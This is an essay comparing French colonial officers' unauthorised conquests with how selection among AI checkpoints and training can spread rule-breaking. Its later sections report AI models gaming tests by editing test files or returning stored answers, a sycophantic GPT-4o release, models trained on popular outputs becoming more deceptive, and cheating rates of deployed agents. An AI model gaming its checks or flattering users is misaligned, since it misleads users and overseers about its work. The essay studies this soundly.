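Another chapter of Anderson's book, *A Theory of Inadvertent Expansion*, explains these conquests in two steps. First, someone on the frontier takes territory, which is most likely when the capital has little control. In 1852 ministers in London waited about four months for a reply from Burma. Capitals also relied on frontier officers for most of their information about the frontier. Shortly before a British agent conquered Zululand on his own initiative in 1879, the colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph."

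The government must then decide whether to keep the territory. It has usually paid much of the cost of conquest by the time it hears the news, politicians and the public rally round the officer, and withdrawal looks like weakness. Anderson finds that governments refuse mainly when keeping the territory is geopolitically risky, for example because it might start a war with another great power. The pressure to accept also protects the officer. Anderson believes governments often rewarded disobedient agents instead of punishing them, so the expected penalty, in Becker's terms, was low.

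Anderson tested the part of the theory about control by checking whether each territory had a telegraph station connected to the global network. In territories with a station, 8% of acquisitions were unauthorised, compared with 38% in those without one. Telegraph lines spread over the century and reached nearby places first, so Anderson controlled for date and distance, along with several other differences, and still found that a station lowered the chance of an acquisition being unauthorised by 23 percentage points. Among risky acquisitions, 9% were unauthorised, compared with 32% of the others. This result is less secure because it loses statistical significance when the analysis controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 cases occurred.

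The telegraph result looks like an incentive effect, because a cable makes disobedience harder to hide without changing who serves on the frontier. But two other explanations fit equally well. A telegraph could also let the capital stop a conquest in time, or let an officer ask permission first. If the minister cabled back his approval, the conquest would count as intentional in Anderson's data, even if the officer would have gone ahead without it.

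### Why the data cannot show whether disobedience paid

The data include only conquests that succeeded and that the government kept. Anderson left out the failures because they are hard to find, since histories contain little about officers' claims that governments quietly disowned. He acknowledges that this may bias the results. The omission means the data can't show whether officers could expect to benefit from disobedience. Anderson's list would be the same whether governments rejected another 55 unauthorised conquests, which would mean officers got their way half the time, or another 495, which would mean they got their way one time in ten.

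The list also records the outcome for the territory but not for the officer, and the two could differ. In 1881 the French government rejected an annexation treaty that Joseph Gallieni had negotiated in West Africa on his own initiative, yet he later became one of France's best-known generals. Following the officers in one conquest is a better way to find out whether disobedience helped careers.

### Four commanders in the Western Sudan

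The Western Sudan lay inland from Senegal, around the upper Niger, mostly in what is now Mali. Klein (2010), in *Conquest of the Sudan*, calls it a military fief, where commanders often made their own policy and ignored their political superiors. France had no settlers or solid business interests there, and the army was the only source of information about its operations. Anderson lists two unauthorised acquisitions in the region, Southern French Sudan in February 1883 and Northern French Sudan in April 1893.

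Lieutenant-Colonel Gustave Borgnis-Desbordes took command of the upper Senegal in September 1880. Early in 1881 he received an order to halt at Kita, but within two weeks he had destroyed a village 15 kilometres further east. The minister removed the governor of Senegal, Louis Brière de l'Isle, over the affair, but the ministry kept Borgnis-Desbordes and came to rely on him as its expert on the region. The following year he sent a column across the Niger to attack the forces of the ruler Samori Touré, and received a reprimand. In February 1883 he began building a fort on the Niger at Bamako. He went home a hero and became a colonel and head of the ministry's division for the upper Senegal and Niger.

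Louis Archinard first served in the Sudan under Borgnis-Desbordes between 1880 and 1884 (Réquin, *Archinard et le Soudan*, 1946). He took command there in 1888. *Conquest and Construction of Indirect Rule in the French Soudan, 1886–1891* (Roberts, 2022) confirms that he captured Segu in 1890. He was also in command in April 1893, the date Anderson gives for the second unauthorised acquisition. Later that year Théophile Delcassé, the minister responsible for colonies, replaced Archinard with a civilian, Albert Grodet, and told Grodet that the period of conquest was over.

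Lieutenant-Colonel Eugène Bonnier held the command until Grodet arrived. On 26 December 1893, the day Grodet reached the colony, Bonnier left Segu for Timbuktu by river with about 200 African riflemen. Major Joseph Joffre followed overland with a larger force. Grodet sent word that he had taken charge, and Bonnier replied that he was inspecting the northern frontier. When Grodet ordered him back, Bonnier answered that he had to rescue his gunboats. Their commander, Lieutenant Boiteux, had ignored Bonnier's order to wait and had gone ahead into the city.

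Grodet dismissed both Bonnier and Joffre on 5 January 1894. Bonnier reached Timbuktu on 10 January, and five days later Tuareg fighters surprised his camp and killed him and some 80 others. Joffre's column then occupied the city. According to McGregor's *Marching to Timbuktu*, Joffre spent the next six months taking revenge on the Tuareg, including groups that had no part in the attack, despite explicit orders to show restraint. The army promoted him to lieutenant-colonel. By 1911 he was chief of the general staff, and he led the French armies in the first years of the First World War.

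A telegraph line had connected Bamako to Senegal since 1883, but Grodet couldn't read the army's messages because someone had removed the code books before he arrived.

### Did Paris or the frontier decide?

Some of these conquests may not have broken any orders. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner (1969), in *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa*, argue that ministers in Paris took the crucial decisions. They date the change in French policy to 1879–80, when the government became willing to make political claims to West African territory and to pay for conquering it. They attribute this change mainly to two ministers, Charles de Freycinet, who ran public works before he became prime minister, and Admiral Jean Jauréguiberry, who was responsible for the navy and the colonies. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner accept that officials and officers in the colonies influenced policy, but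 not that they made it.

The ministry's papers support this view for the early years. In January 1881 an official warned Jauréguiberry's successor, Admiral Cloué, that the instructions for Borgnis-Desbordes's campaign contradicted the minister's solemn declarations that his policy was peaceful. Jauréguiberry returned to office early in 1882 and ordered the occupation of Bamako that August. Borgnis-Desbordes was therefore carrying out a minister's decision when he built the fort there in February 1883. Anderson lists Southern French Sudan as unauthorised in that same month. Anderson's case may cover more than Bamako, but the fort itself should not count as rule-breaking.

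Borgnis-Desbordes pushed towards the Niger under both ministers. Doing so violated his orders in 1881 but not in 1883, mainly because the minister had changed, so explaining the difference requires neither an incentive effect nor a selection effect.

The disagreement with Anderson is narrower than it first appears, because Newbury and Kanya-Forstner were explaining how the conquest began. Ministers could have started it and then lost control. Kanya-Forstner had also written a doctoral thesis on the military's role in French policy towards the Sudan up to 1899. Archives Hub, a catalogue of archive collections, records that it became a book subtitled *a study of French military imperialism*.

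By the time of the march on Timbuktu, officers were clearly exceeding their orders. Historians disagree about whether Bonnier set out with strict orders against the expedition or with no instructions at all. He was defying orders at the latest when he received Grodet's order to return and kept going. His replies called the march a tour of inspection, which suggests he knew he lacked the authority to take Timbuktu. McGregor adds that Bonnier had told his subordinates to obey the new governor in everything except military matters.

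### Did selection fill the command with rule-breakers?

Selection can explain the disobedience only if officers already differed in how readily they exceeded orders. The evidence that they did is thin. Klein mentions a commander named Frey, who thought the Sudan had no resources or prospects and that its only lucrative trade was in slaves. Frey had less reason than the others to want more of the Sudan, but an officer can doubt the value of a conquest and still exceed his orders. Gallieni negotiated where Borgnis-Desbordes attacked, but he wrote in his 1881 report that his treaty with the ruler of Segu need last only a few years, until France controlled the river, so the two men differed more over methods than over aims. Joffre had come out in 1892 to build a railway, and McGregor describes him as a willing accomplice in a scheme his superior had devised.

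McGregor suggests one way sorting could have concentrated bold officers in Africa. A young officer who saw how the colonial army behaved could return to tedious garrison duty in France, or stay and make a career by the same methods. If scrupulous officers tended to leave, those who stayed would have been more willing to disobey orders. But nobody can judge the size of this effect without knowing how many left and how they had behaved.

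Disobedience must also have helped officers to keep or gain commands. The careers of the best-known officers are mixed:

| Officer | Unauthorised conduct | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Borgnis-Desbordes | Destroyed a village beyond his halting point in 1881 and attacked across the Niger in 1882 | A reprimand, then promotion after the authorised occupation of Bamako |
| Archinard | Held the command during the unauthorised expansion of 1893 | Lost the command, but later became a general |
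| Bonnier | Marched on Timbuktu and ignored an order to return | Dismissal, and death ten days later |
| Joffre | Joined the march and defied orders to show restraint | Dismissal by the governor, then promotion |
| Boiteux | Entered Timbuktu against Bonnier's orders | Thirty days' confinement to quarters |

An officer could evidently disobey and still be promoted. But five careers cannot show that disobedient officers were promoted more often than obedient ones, especially since these officers are known today largely because of what they conquered. The histories would not mention an obedient major who guarded a depot for three years and then became a lieutenant-colonel on schedule.

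The army may also have been rewarding victory rather than disobedience. After Bonnier's death, critics in Paris blamed him mainly for carelessness, such as failing to post enough sentries. Exceeding orders may have given officers more chances to win, but it also put them in more danger. Bonnier and nearly all the European officers with him died on the march on Timbuktu.

Boiteux's punishment shows that these officers did not tolerate all disobedience. He had taken a famous city with a handful of men, but he left his boats exposed and the Tuareg killed nearly 20 of the sailors. Bonnier, who was himself ignoring an order to turn back, confined him for disobeying orders.

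The officials who were supposed to control the army didn't stay in their posts long. Governor Vallon of Senegal resigned in 1882 after Borgnis-Desbordes had forced him to hand over the colony's garrison for the campaign. Grodet took the blame for every military failure after his arrival, and Paris recalled him in 1895 and replaced him with a colonel. A governor who expects to be gone within two years can do little to deter disobedience, so this turnover would have helped rule-breaking persist whether selection or incentives had produced it.

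The best evidence for selection concerns whether commanders were succeeded by men like themselves. Archinard and Bonnier both learned their trade under Borgnis-Desbordes. The French national library lists photographs from Borgnis-Desbordes's 1882 mission among its documents on Bonnier, who was later Borgnis-Desbordes's orderly officer from 1886 to 1893. When Bonnier took over from Archinard, he followed Archinard's plan for seizing Timbuktu. Borgnis-Desbordes himself had risen under Brière de l'Isle, and his post at the ministry from 1883 gave him a chance to help his former subordinates.

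Close ties do not prove that anyone chose these men because they would ignore Paris. All three commanders came from the marine artillery, a small corps in which most senior officers would have known one another, and a patron may simply prefer people whose competence he has seen. The succession was also broken, since Frey and Gallieni held the command between Borgnis-Desbordes and Archinard. Joffre, whose career gained the most from Timbuktu, was an engineer from outside this circle. He left the Sudan in 1894, so his promotion did not put another rule-breaker in charge there.

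### Did officers disobey in order to rise?

The officers very probably knew that a successful conquest could help their careers. France was at peace in Europe from 1871 to 1914, and McGregor writes that combat in Africa or Indochina was the only way to rise quickly and that the army rarely punished officers who won. Bonnier had spent seven years working for a man who had ignored an order to halt and had since become a general.

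It is harder to show that officers disobeyed orders to win promotion. McGregor attributes this motive to colonial officers as a group but doesn't quote any officer who admits to it. He thinks Joffre went overseas mainly because his wife had died young. Anderson lists promotion alongside other motives, including glory, fear of attack and the value of the land, and says the strength of these motives varied considerably from place to place. McGregor describes Bonnier as obsessed with becoming the conqueror of Timbuktu. If Bonnier acted for fame, withholding promotion might not have stopped him.

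Borgnis-Desbordes's career allows a rough comparison of the same officer before and after a reward. He disobeyed in 1881, found that the ministry valued him more than ever, and went further in 1882, which is consistent with an incentive effect. However, he first disobeyed before anyone had rewarded him for it, and in 1882 he started from a base much closer to the Niger, so he would have gone further even if he was no more inclined to attack than before.

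The officers' response to Grodet's arrival doesn't separate selection effects from incentive effects, even though his arrival raised the penalty for disobedience. Bonnier carried on after his dismissal, and Joffre kept defying orders after he had taken the city. Men who would have disobeyed whatever the penalty would act this way, but so would men who expected a victory to cancel the punishment, as it did for Joffre.

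The evidence slightly favours selection as an explanation of who commanded the Sudan, but not of how the colonial army as a whole behaved. Even that slight advantage may be due to which records survive. Armies record who served under whom, but an officer who disobeyed to win promotion had good reason not to put his motive in writing. The personnel files of everyone who served in the Sudan between 1880 and 1895, including those who obeyed and never rose, would be much better evidence.

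## Selection among AI checkpoints and model lineages

An AI developer can save every checkpoint it rejects and test it again later, whereas historians have lost track of most of the obedient officers who were never promoted. Developers also choose among candidates far more often than an army promotes commanders.

### Where developers keep or drop candidates

Between one model and its successor, a developer usually selects at several points:

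| Stage | What varies | What decides retention | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking outputs to train on | Several answers by one model to the same request | A score, or the preference of a judge or audience | A greater tendency to give answers like the winner |
| Choosing a checkpoint or run | Models saved at different times, or trained with different data, settings or random starting points | Results on tests of ability, safety and cost | All the checkpoint's weights |
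| Testing versions on users | A few finished candidates | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and how often people return | All the candidate's weights |
| Releasing one | The leading candidate and the version already in use | Managers' judgement of the test results and of staff opinion | Identical copies for every user |
| Building the next model | The existing models that could serve as a starting point | Performance, cost and convenience | Weights, outputs or training recipe |

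When a developer picks outputs to train on, it selects among answers, but the model itself is kept and its behavior changes. This makes the change hard to classify as a selection effect or an incentive effect, and the same difficulty arises with every reinforcement learning update. At the three stages after that, the developer keeps or drops whole models, so any resulting rise in rule-breaking is clearly a selection effect.

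Inheritance is also complete at those stages, because a copied checkpoint has every habit of the original, including habits that nobody tested for.

The stages can reinforce one another. If rule-breaking candidates were twice as likely as others to survive each of four stages, their odds would rise 16-fold, so an initial share of 10% would grow to 64%. A single strict safety test could cancel this increase, but only if it measured the kind of rule-breaking that the stages favored.

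### Twenty checkpoints and a flawed test

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and keeps whichever scores highest on a test of 100 programming tasks. The instructions forbid code that works only on the test. Ten of the tasks are flawed, so a program can pass them by recognising the test's inputs and returning stored answers. Seventeen checkpoints follow the instructions and pass 60 tasks on average, including six of the ten flawed ones. The other three are no better at programming but learned to return stored answers during training, so they pass all ten flawed tasks and average 64. Individual scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 4 points.

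If the trick brought no advantage, one of the three exploiters would score highest 15% of the time. With a four-point advantage, one of them scores highest about 52% of the time. If the flaw affected 20 tasks instead of ten, the advantage would be eight points, and one of them would score highest about 88% of the time. A modest advantage matters this much because the developer keeps only the top scorer, much as Smaldino and McElreath's program copied only the best of ten laboratories.

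The developer may also end up with a checkpoint that is worse at programming. A checkpoint that scores 66 by exploiting the test would have scored about 62 on a sound one, so it could beat a checkpoint that scored 65 without exploiting it.

Suppose the developer builds its next 20 candidates from the winner and selects among them with the same test. If the winner was an exploiter, all its successors keep the trick. If the winner was not an exploiter, training again produces three exploiters among the 20. The chance that the lineage is still free of the trick is 48% after one generation, 23% after two and 11% after three.

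As with the hundred officers, no candidate has to change its conduct or intend anything. But the example assumes that nobody reads the winner's code, since a programmer who did would probably notice the stored answers.

### An outer loop that copied the best fifth

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early demonstration that selection among learners can bring out behaviour that ordinary training does not. It studies programs that alter the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can get better at predicting clicks either by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Its designers usually want it to improve only by learning what readers like.

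One way to prevent the unwanted method is to make the program short-sighted by rewarding each prediction or action only for its immediate result. Krueger and colleagues trained short-sighted learners and then added population-based training, an established technique in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It usually also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the learner.

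The researchers describe the outer loop as "revealing" an incentive previously hidden from the learners. This is a selection effect under the definitions used for officers, because the outer loop works by changing which learners remain.

They tried this in two very simple environments, which they call unit tests after the small checks programmers run on parts of a program. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. The penalty is the squared error, so guessing just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now but makes the next round's prediction easier. A short-sighted learner should keep guessing zero.

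In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is

R = C₀ − ½ × C₁ − ½

where C₀ is 1 if it cooperated in the previous round and C₁ is 1 if it cooperates now, and each is 0 otherwise. Defecting always brings half a point more in the current round. Over many rounds, though, a learner that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. Odd as it sounds, the researchers wanted defection, because cooperating here means giving up reward now to improve the learner's own later circumstances.

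The learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. A large population was more likely to include an unusual learner that did well by cooperating, and frequent copying gave the outer loop more chances to spread that learner. Each learner's own training pushed it towards defection, so selection in these runs was strong enough to overcome training.

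Learners cooperated even when the outer loop ranked them after every round, too often to compare long-run results. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, which raises its current reward, while a habitual defector's reward is lowered by its own previous defection. Ranking learners on one round's reward therefore tends to favour cooperators.

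Agents could also fail without selection. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop, because of the same link between past and present moves. This happened only from starting conditions the researchers set specially. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

### The recommender simulation and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Users become more interested in the topic of the top article. Types of user who like what they see visit more often, and the others visit less often.

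Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, each with its own copy of the user population. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. It made no random changes to settings in this experiment, so copying was the only difference from the comparison runs.

Recommenders under selection became accurate sooner. Their user populations and their users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The designers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection amplified them. A more accurate recommender might change its users more even without selection, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders under selection had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low.

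As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping, which moves learners between environments so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. There are as many copies of the environment as learners, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's rank.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, except that a population of ten learners with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, swapping did not significantly affect how much the users changed under selection, and without the outer loop it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think swapping was unsuitable there because the user populations drift apart, so the best recommendation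 in one copy may be wrong in another.

Like Ofria's digital organisms, these learners violated what their designers intended, not a rule they had been given. They were also tiny, and the one in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable parameter. The experiment therefore establishes the mechanism but not how strongly it acts on large models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because the new version was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This behaviour broke the company's published guidelines for its models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

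OpenAI had chosen this version from many. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, and found that engineers had made the candidates with slightly different recipes. The engineers narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

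The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, its other tests generally looked good, and it launched HH because of the positive results from users. It has since called this the wrong decision. The launch put copies of HH in front of a very large public. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, reports that ChatGPT has 500 million users a week.

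The people who chose HH did not want a flattering model, but it won on a measure that flattery improves. It is unclear how much of the problem this choice caused, because training had already pushed the model toward flattery. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so engineers who kept or dropped changes one at a time could easily miss their combined effect.

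An outsider can't measure the selection effect without knowing how sycophantic the losing candidates were, and neither OpenAI nor the Times has given those figures. If all the finalists flattered users equally, the sycophancy came entirely from training and the user test made no difference to it.

The withdrawal shows how a habit can survive selection without helping. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. Sycophancy didn't make GG better at maths, but both were in the same weights, so OpenAI couldn't restore one without the other. Similarly, a habit of exceeding orders can spread among officers if those who have it are promoted for speaking the local language.

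### Training on the outputs that win

Picking outputs by their popularity can also increase misconduct. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by another AI model chose between them. The researchers discarded the losing message and trained the model on the winning one and the reasoning behind it.

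GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for several kinds of misconduct. This is the percentage of messages it flagged, before and after training:

| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
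| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most of them slightly. The models had explicit instructions to remain truthful, so the false claims broke a rule, but the populist rhetoric didn't necessarily break one. In a variant of the method, the models also learned to predict what the audience would say about each message. One model trained this way advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't penalise the made-up detail.

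The variant also produced the paper's most striking figure, a 189% increase in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama the 6.3-point gain in sales raised deception by 5.7%, and the method that raised it by 14.0% gave a 5.9-point gain. The abstract's election figures also pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

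Winning and misconduct did not always increase together. After training on winning sales pitches, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won barely more often. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Training a model on its own writing may change its conduct regardless of what the audience likes. A comparison run trained on randomly chosen messages would measure that effect. The experiment is good evidence that training on popular outputs can make a model less honest, but weaker evidence that the audience's preference for dishonest messages was the reason.

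### What a successor inherits

If a developer builds the next model by continuing to train the old weights, the old model's behaviors stay unless the new training removes them. If the developer instead trains a new model on the old one's answers, which is called distillation, the developer can first filter out answers that break rules. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this filtering may not be enough to keep the new model from learning to break rules.

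Cloud and colleagues reported the phenomenon in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any references to owls, they trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to love owls too. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that misalignment and unsafe behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

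In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on seven new tasks. They cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that explains why the content of the data need not matter. If the teacher and student started with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

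Shared starting weights also seem to matter in practice. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same one, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no transfer when teacher and student come from different original models. This channel therefore operates mainly within a lineage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the teacher determines which way the student's behavior shifts and the data determine how far.

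Subliminal learning may be too fragile to matter much, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the model being given similar instructions in training and in use. In one test, a student model trained by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% for a model that never had the training.

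If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning should matter little to a developer that trains all of a new model's weights and sells it for use under many different instructions. One reason for doubt is that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI has not disclosed.

Old weights, reused recipes and visible examples are probably more important channels, and a developer can carry a habit forward through any of them without noticing. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more generally that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. That is a prediction, and developers can also train a habit out.

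### Family trees on Hugging Face

Companies rarely publish the history of their own models, so the best public records of lineages come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and modify one another's. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the site's records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. One model released by IBM had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

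Models evidently differ greatly in how many successors they leave, and successors resemble their relatives. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions attached to the models, which list details such as licence, language and task, and found that members of the same family had more in common than random pairs did. But models with the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so developers seem to make similar changes to whatever model they start from.

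The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, usually to more permissive terms. Some of these changes departed from the terms of the original licence. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement, which restricts what people may use the model for. Developers who replaced that licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't contain those restrictions.

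The rule-breakers here are the people who upload models, not the models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal action, which would be an incentive effect. Carelessness may also contribute. About 30% of derived models have documentation marked as automatically generated, and some uploaders may never have read the original terms.

Selection can explain the trend only if models with looser licences attract more successors, and the licence figures don't measure this. A licence change between parent and child belongs in the change term of the Price equation. The records also don't cover how the models behave. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that few downloads from the site were of models with a long ancestry, with those modified two or more times accounting for 7%.

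### Which links hold for deployed models

Deployed models differ in how often they break rules. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios by finding ways to score without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

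These rates do not show that developers retain cheaters, because the list includes only released models and there are no rejected candidates to compare them with. The differences could come entirely from training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often pick up the habit in training, when they earn rewards for passing a check whether or not they have done the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. This suggests that a company's methods matter a good deal, and it shows that a model does not have to cheat much to be released.

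Direct evidence also shows that cheating can improve a test result. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. A developer that relied on such a result could keep the model for an ability it lacks.

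There is much less evidence that developers actually keep models because of rule-breaking. In the clearest public case, OpenAI approved a sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users liked it. But that was one decision about one habit, and we don't know how sycophantic the rejected candidates were. The claim that other deployed models were kept because of rule-breaking is inferred from the facts that developers choose models by test results and that rule-breaking can raise those results.

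Inheritance is certain when a developer copies a checkpoint exactly, and experiments have demonstrated it well when one model learns from another's outputs. But estimates of how much rule-breaking passes from one commercial model to its successor rest mostly on inference.

Nobody has demonstrated that rule-breaking accumulates over several generations of deployed models, as it does in the example of the 20 checkpoints. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4o, is a counterexample because it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can therefore select against a habit in one generation and come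 under pressure to bring it back in the next.

Developers already have much of what they need to measure the selection effect. They could run the same cheating test on every candidate in a round, including the rejected ones, and compare the winner's cheating rate with the average. If winners cheated more than average across many rounds, that would be strong evidence of selection for cheating or for something correlated with it.

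## Reinforcement learning: selection that can produce incentive-driven agents

Suppose a developer trains a model to fix software bugs and rewards it whenever the program passes its tests. In one attempt out of ten, the model edits the test file so that any program would pass, although its instructions forbid this. Those attempts always earn the reward, and after enough training the model edits the tests almost every time.

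This looks like an incentive effect, because a single model changed its conduct after cheating was rewarded, just as the clerk did after finding that forms went through faster with a box left blank. It also looks like a selection effect, acting on the model's attempts rather than on whole checkpoints. The attempts differ, training makes the high-scoring kinds more frequent, and later attempts resemble earlier ones that scored well.

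A training update can be correctly described either as selection among the model's outputs or as a change in the model itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation holds exactly for an update if the members of the group are the model's outputs. The number of places a member fills is then the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. The update doesn't alter whether a given answer cheats, so the change term is zero and the whole rise in cheating counts as selection. But if the model is the only member, it fills one place before the update and one after, so the whole rise falls into the change term.

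We therefore can't tell from the choice of label whether the finished model edits tests out of habit or because it has worked out what its grader will score highly. The difference matters most once training stops and the weights stay fixed. A clerk would probably drop the habit after a few forms were returned. A deployed model with a similar habit will keep it even if cheating no longer raises its score, whereas a reward-seeking model may stop as soon as it learns that the grader has changed.

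### How a rewarded behaviour spreads

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses a policy gradient, which makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the average.

This closely resembles the replicator equation, which gives the growth of a behaviour's share as

dp/dt = p × (r − r̄)

where p is the behaviour's share of all attempts, r is its average reward and r̄ is the average reward of all attempts. A behaviour grows in proportion to how common it already is and to its advantage.

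The research group Geodesic uses a simple model of training in which honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeds. If 10% of attempts cheat, the average reward is 0.82. Cheating earns 0.18 more than that, so its share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. The rate rises to 0.05 when half of the attempts cheat, then falls back to 0.018 when 90% cheat, because cheating then earns only 0.02 more than the average. The share of cheating therefore follows the same S-shaped rise as among the hundred officers.

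The likeness is imperfect, because a policy gradient adjusts the model's weights and changes each behaviour's share only indirectly. In Geodesic's model, each behaviour has a logit, a number that sets how likely it is relative to the others. An update changes the logit in proportion to p × (r − r̄), whereas in the replicator equation the share itself changes by that amount. A rare behaviour is therefore hard to reinforce, both because the model seldom tries it, so training seldom rewards it, and because a given rise in its logit adds little to its share.

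With only two behaviours, the comparison is easiest in the logarithm of the odds, L:

replicator equation: dL/dt = g

policy gradient: dL/dt = 2g × p × (1 − p)

Here g is the difference in reward between cheating and honest work, or 0.2 in the example. These are the times cheating takes to reach half of all attempts:

| Starting share of cheating | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
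| 10% | 11 | 33 |
| 1% | 23 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 2,532 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column mean anything. Starting from one attempt in a thousand instead of one in ten takes about three times as long under the replicator equation and about 76 times as long under the policy gradient. (A variant called the natural gradient removes the difference and follows the replicator equation exactly.)

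The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version of the policy-gradient equation to forecast how behaviours change in real training. The model's developers measured how common each behaviour was just before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single training run, they predicted the changes better from both measurements than from the first alone.

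Experiments with models trained from scratch on open data also show how much the starting point matters. When researchers used reinforcement learning to train these models on mathematics problems, the models consistently converged on one dominant output pattern already present in their pretraining text. Larger and smaller models converged on different patterns even with the same pretraining text, so the mixture of text alone didn't determine which pattern became dominant.

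### Where the likeness to the replicator equation fails

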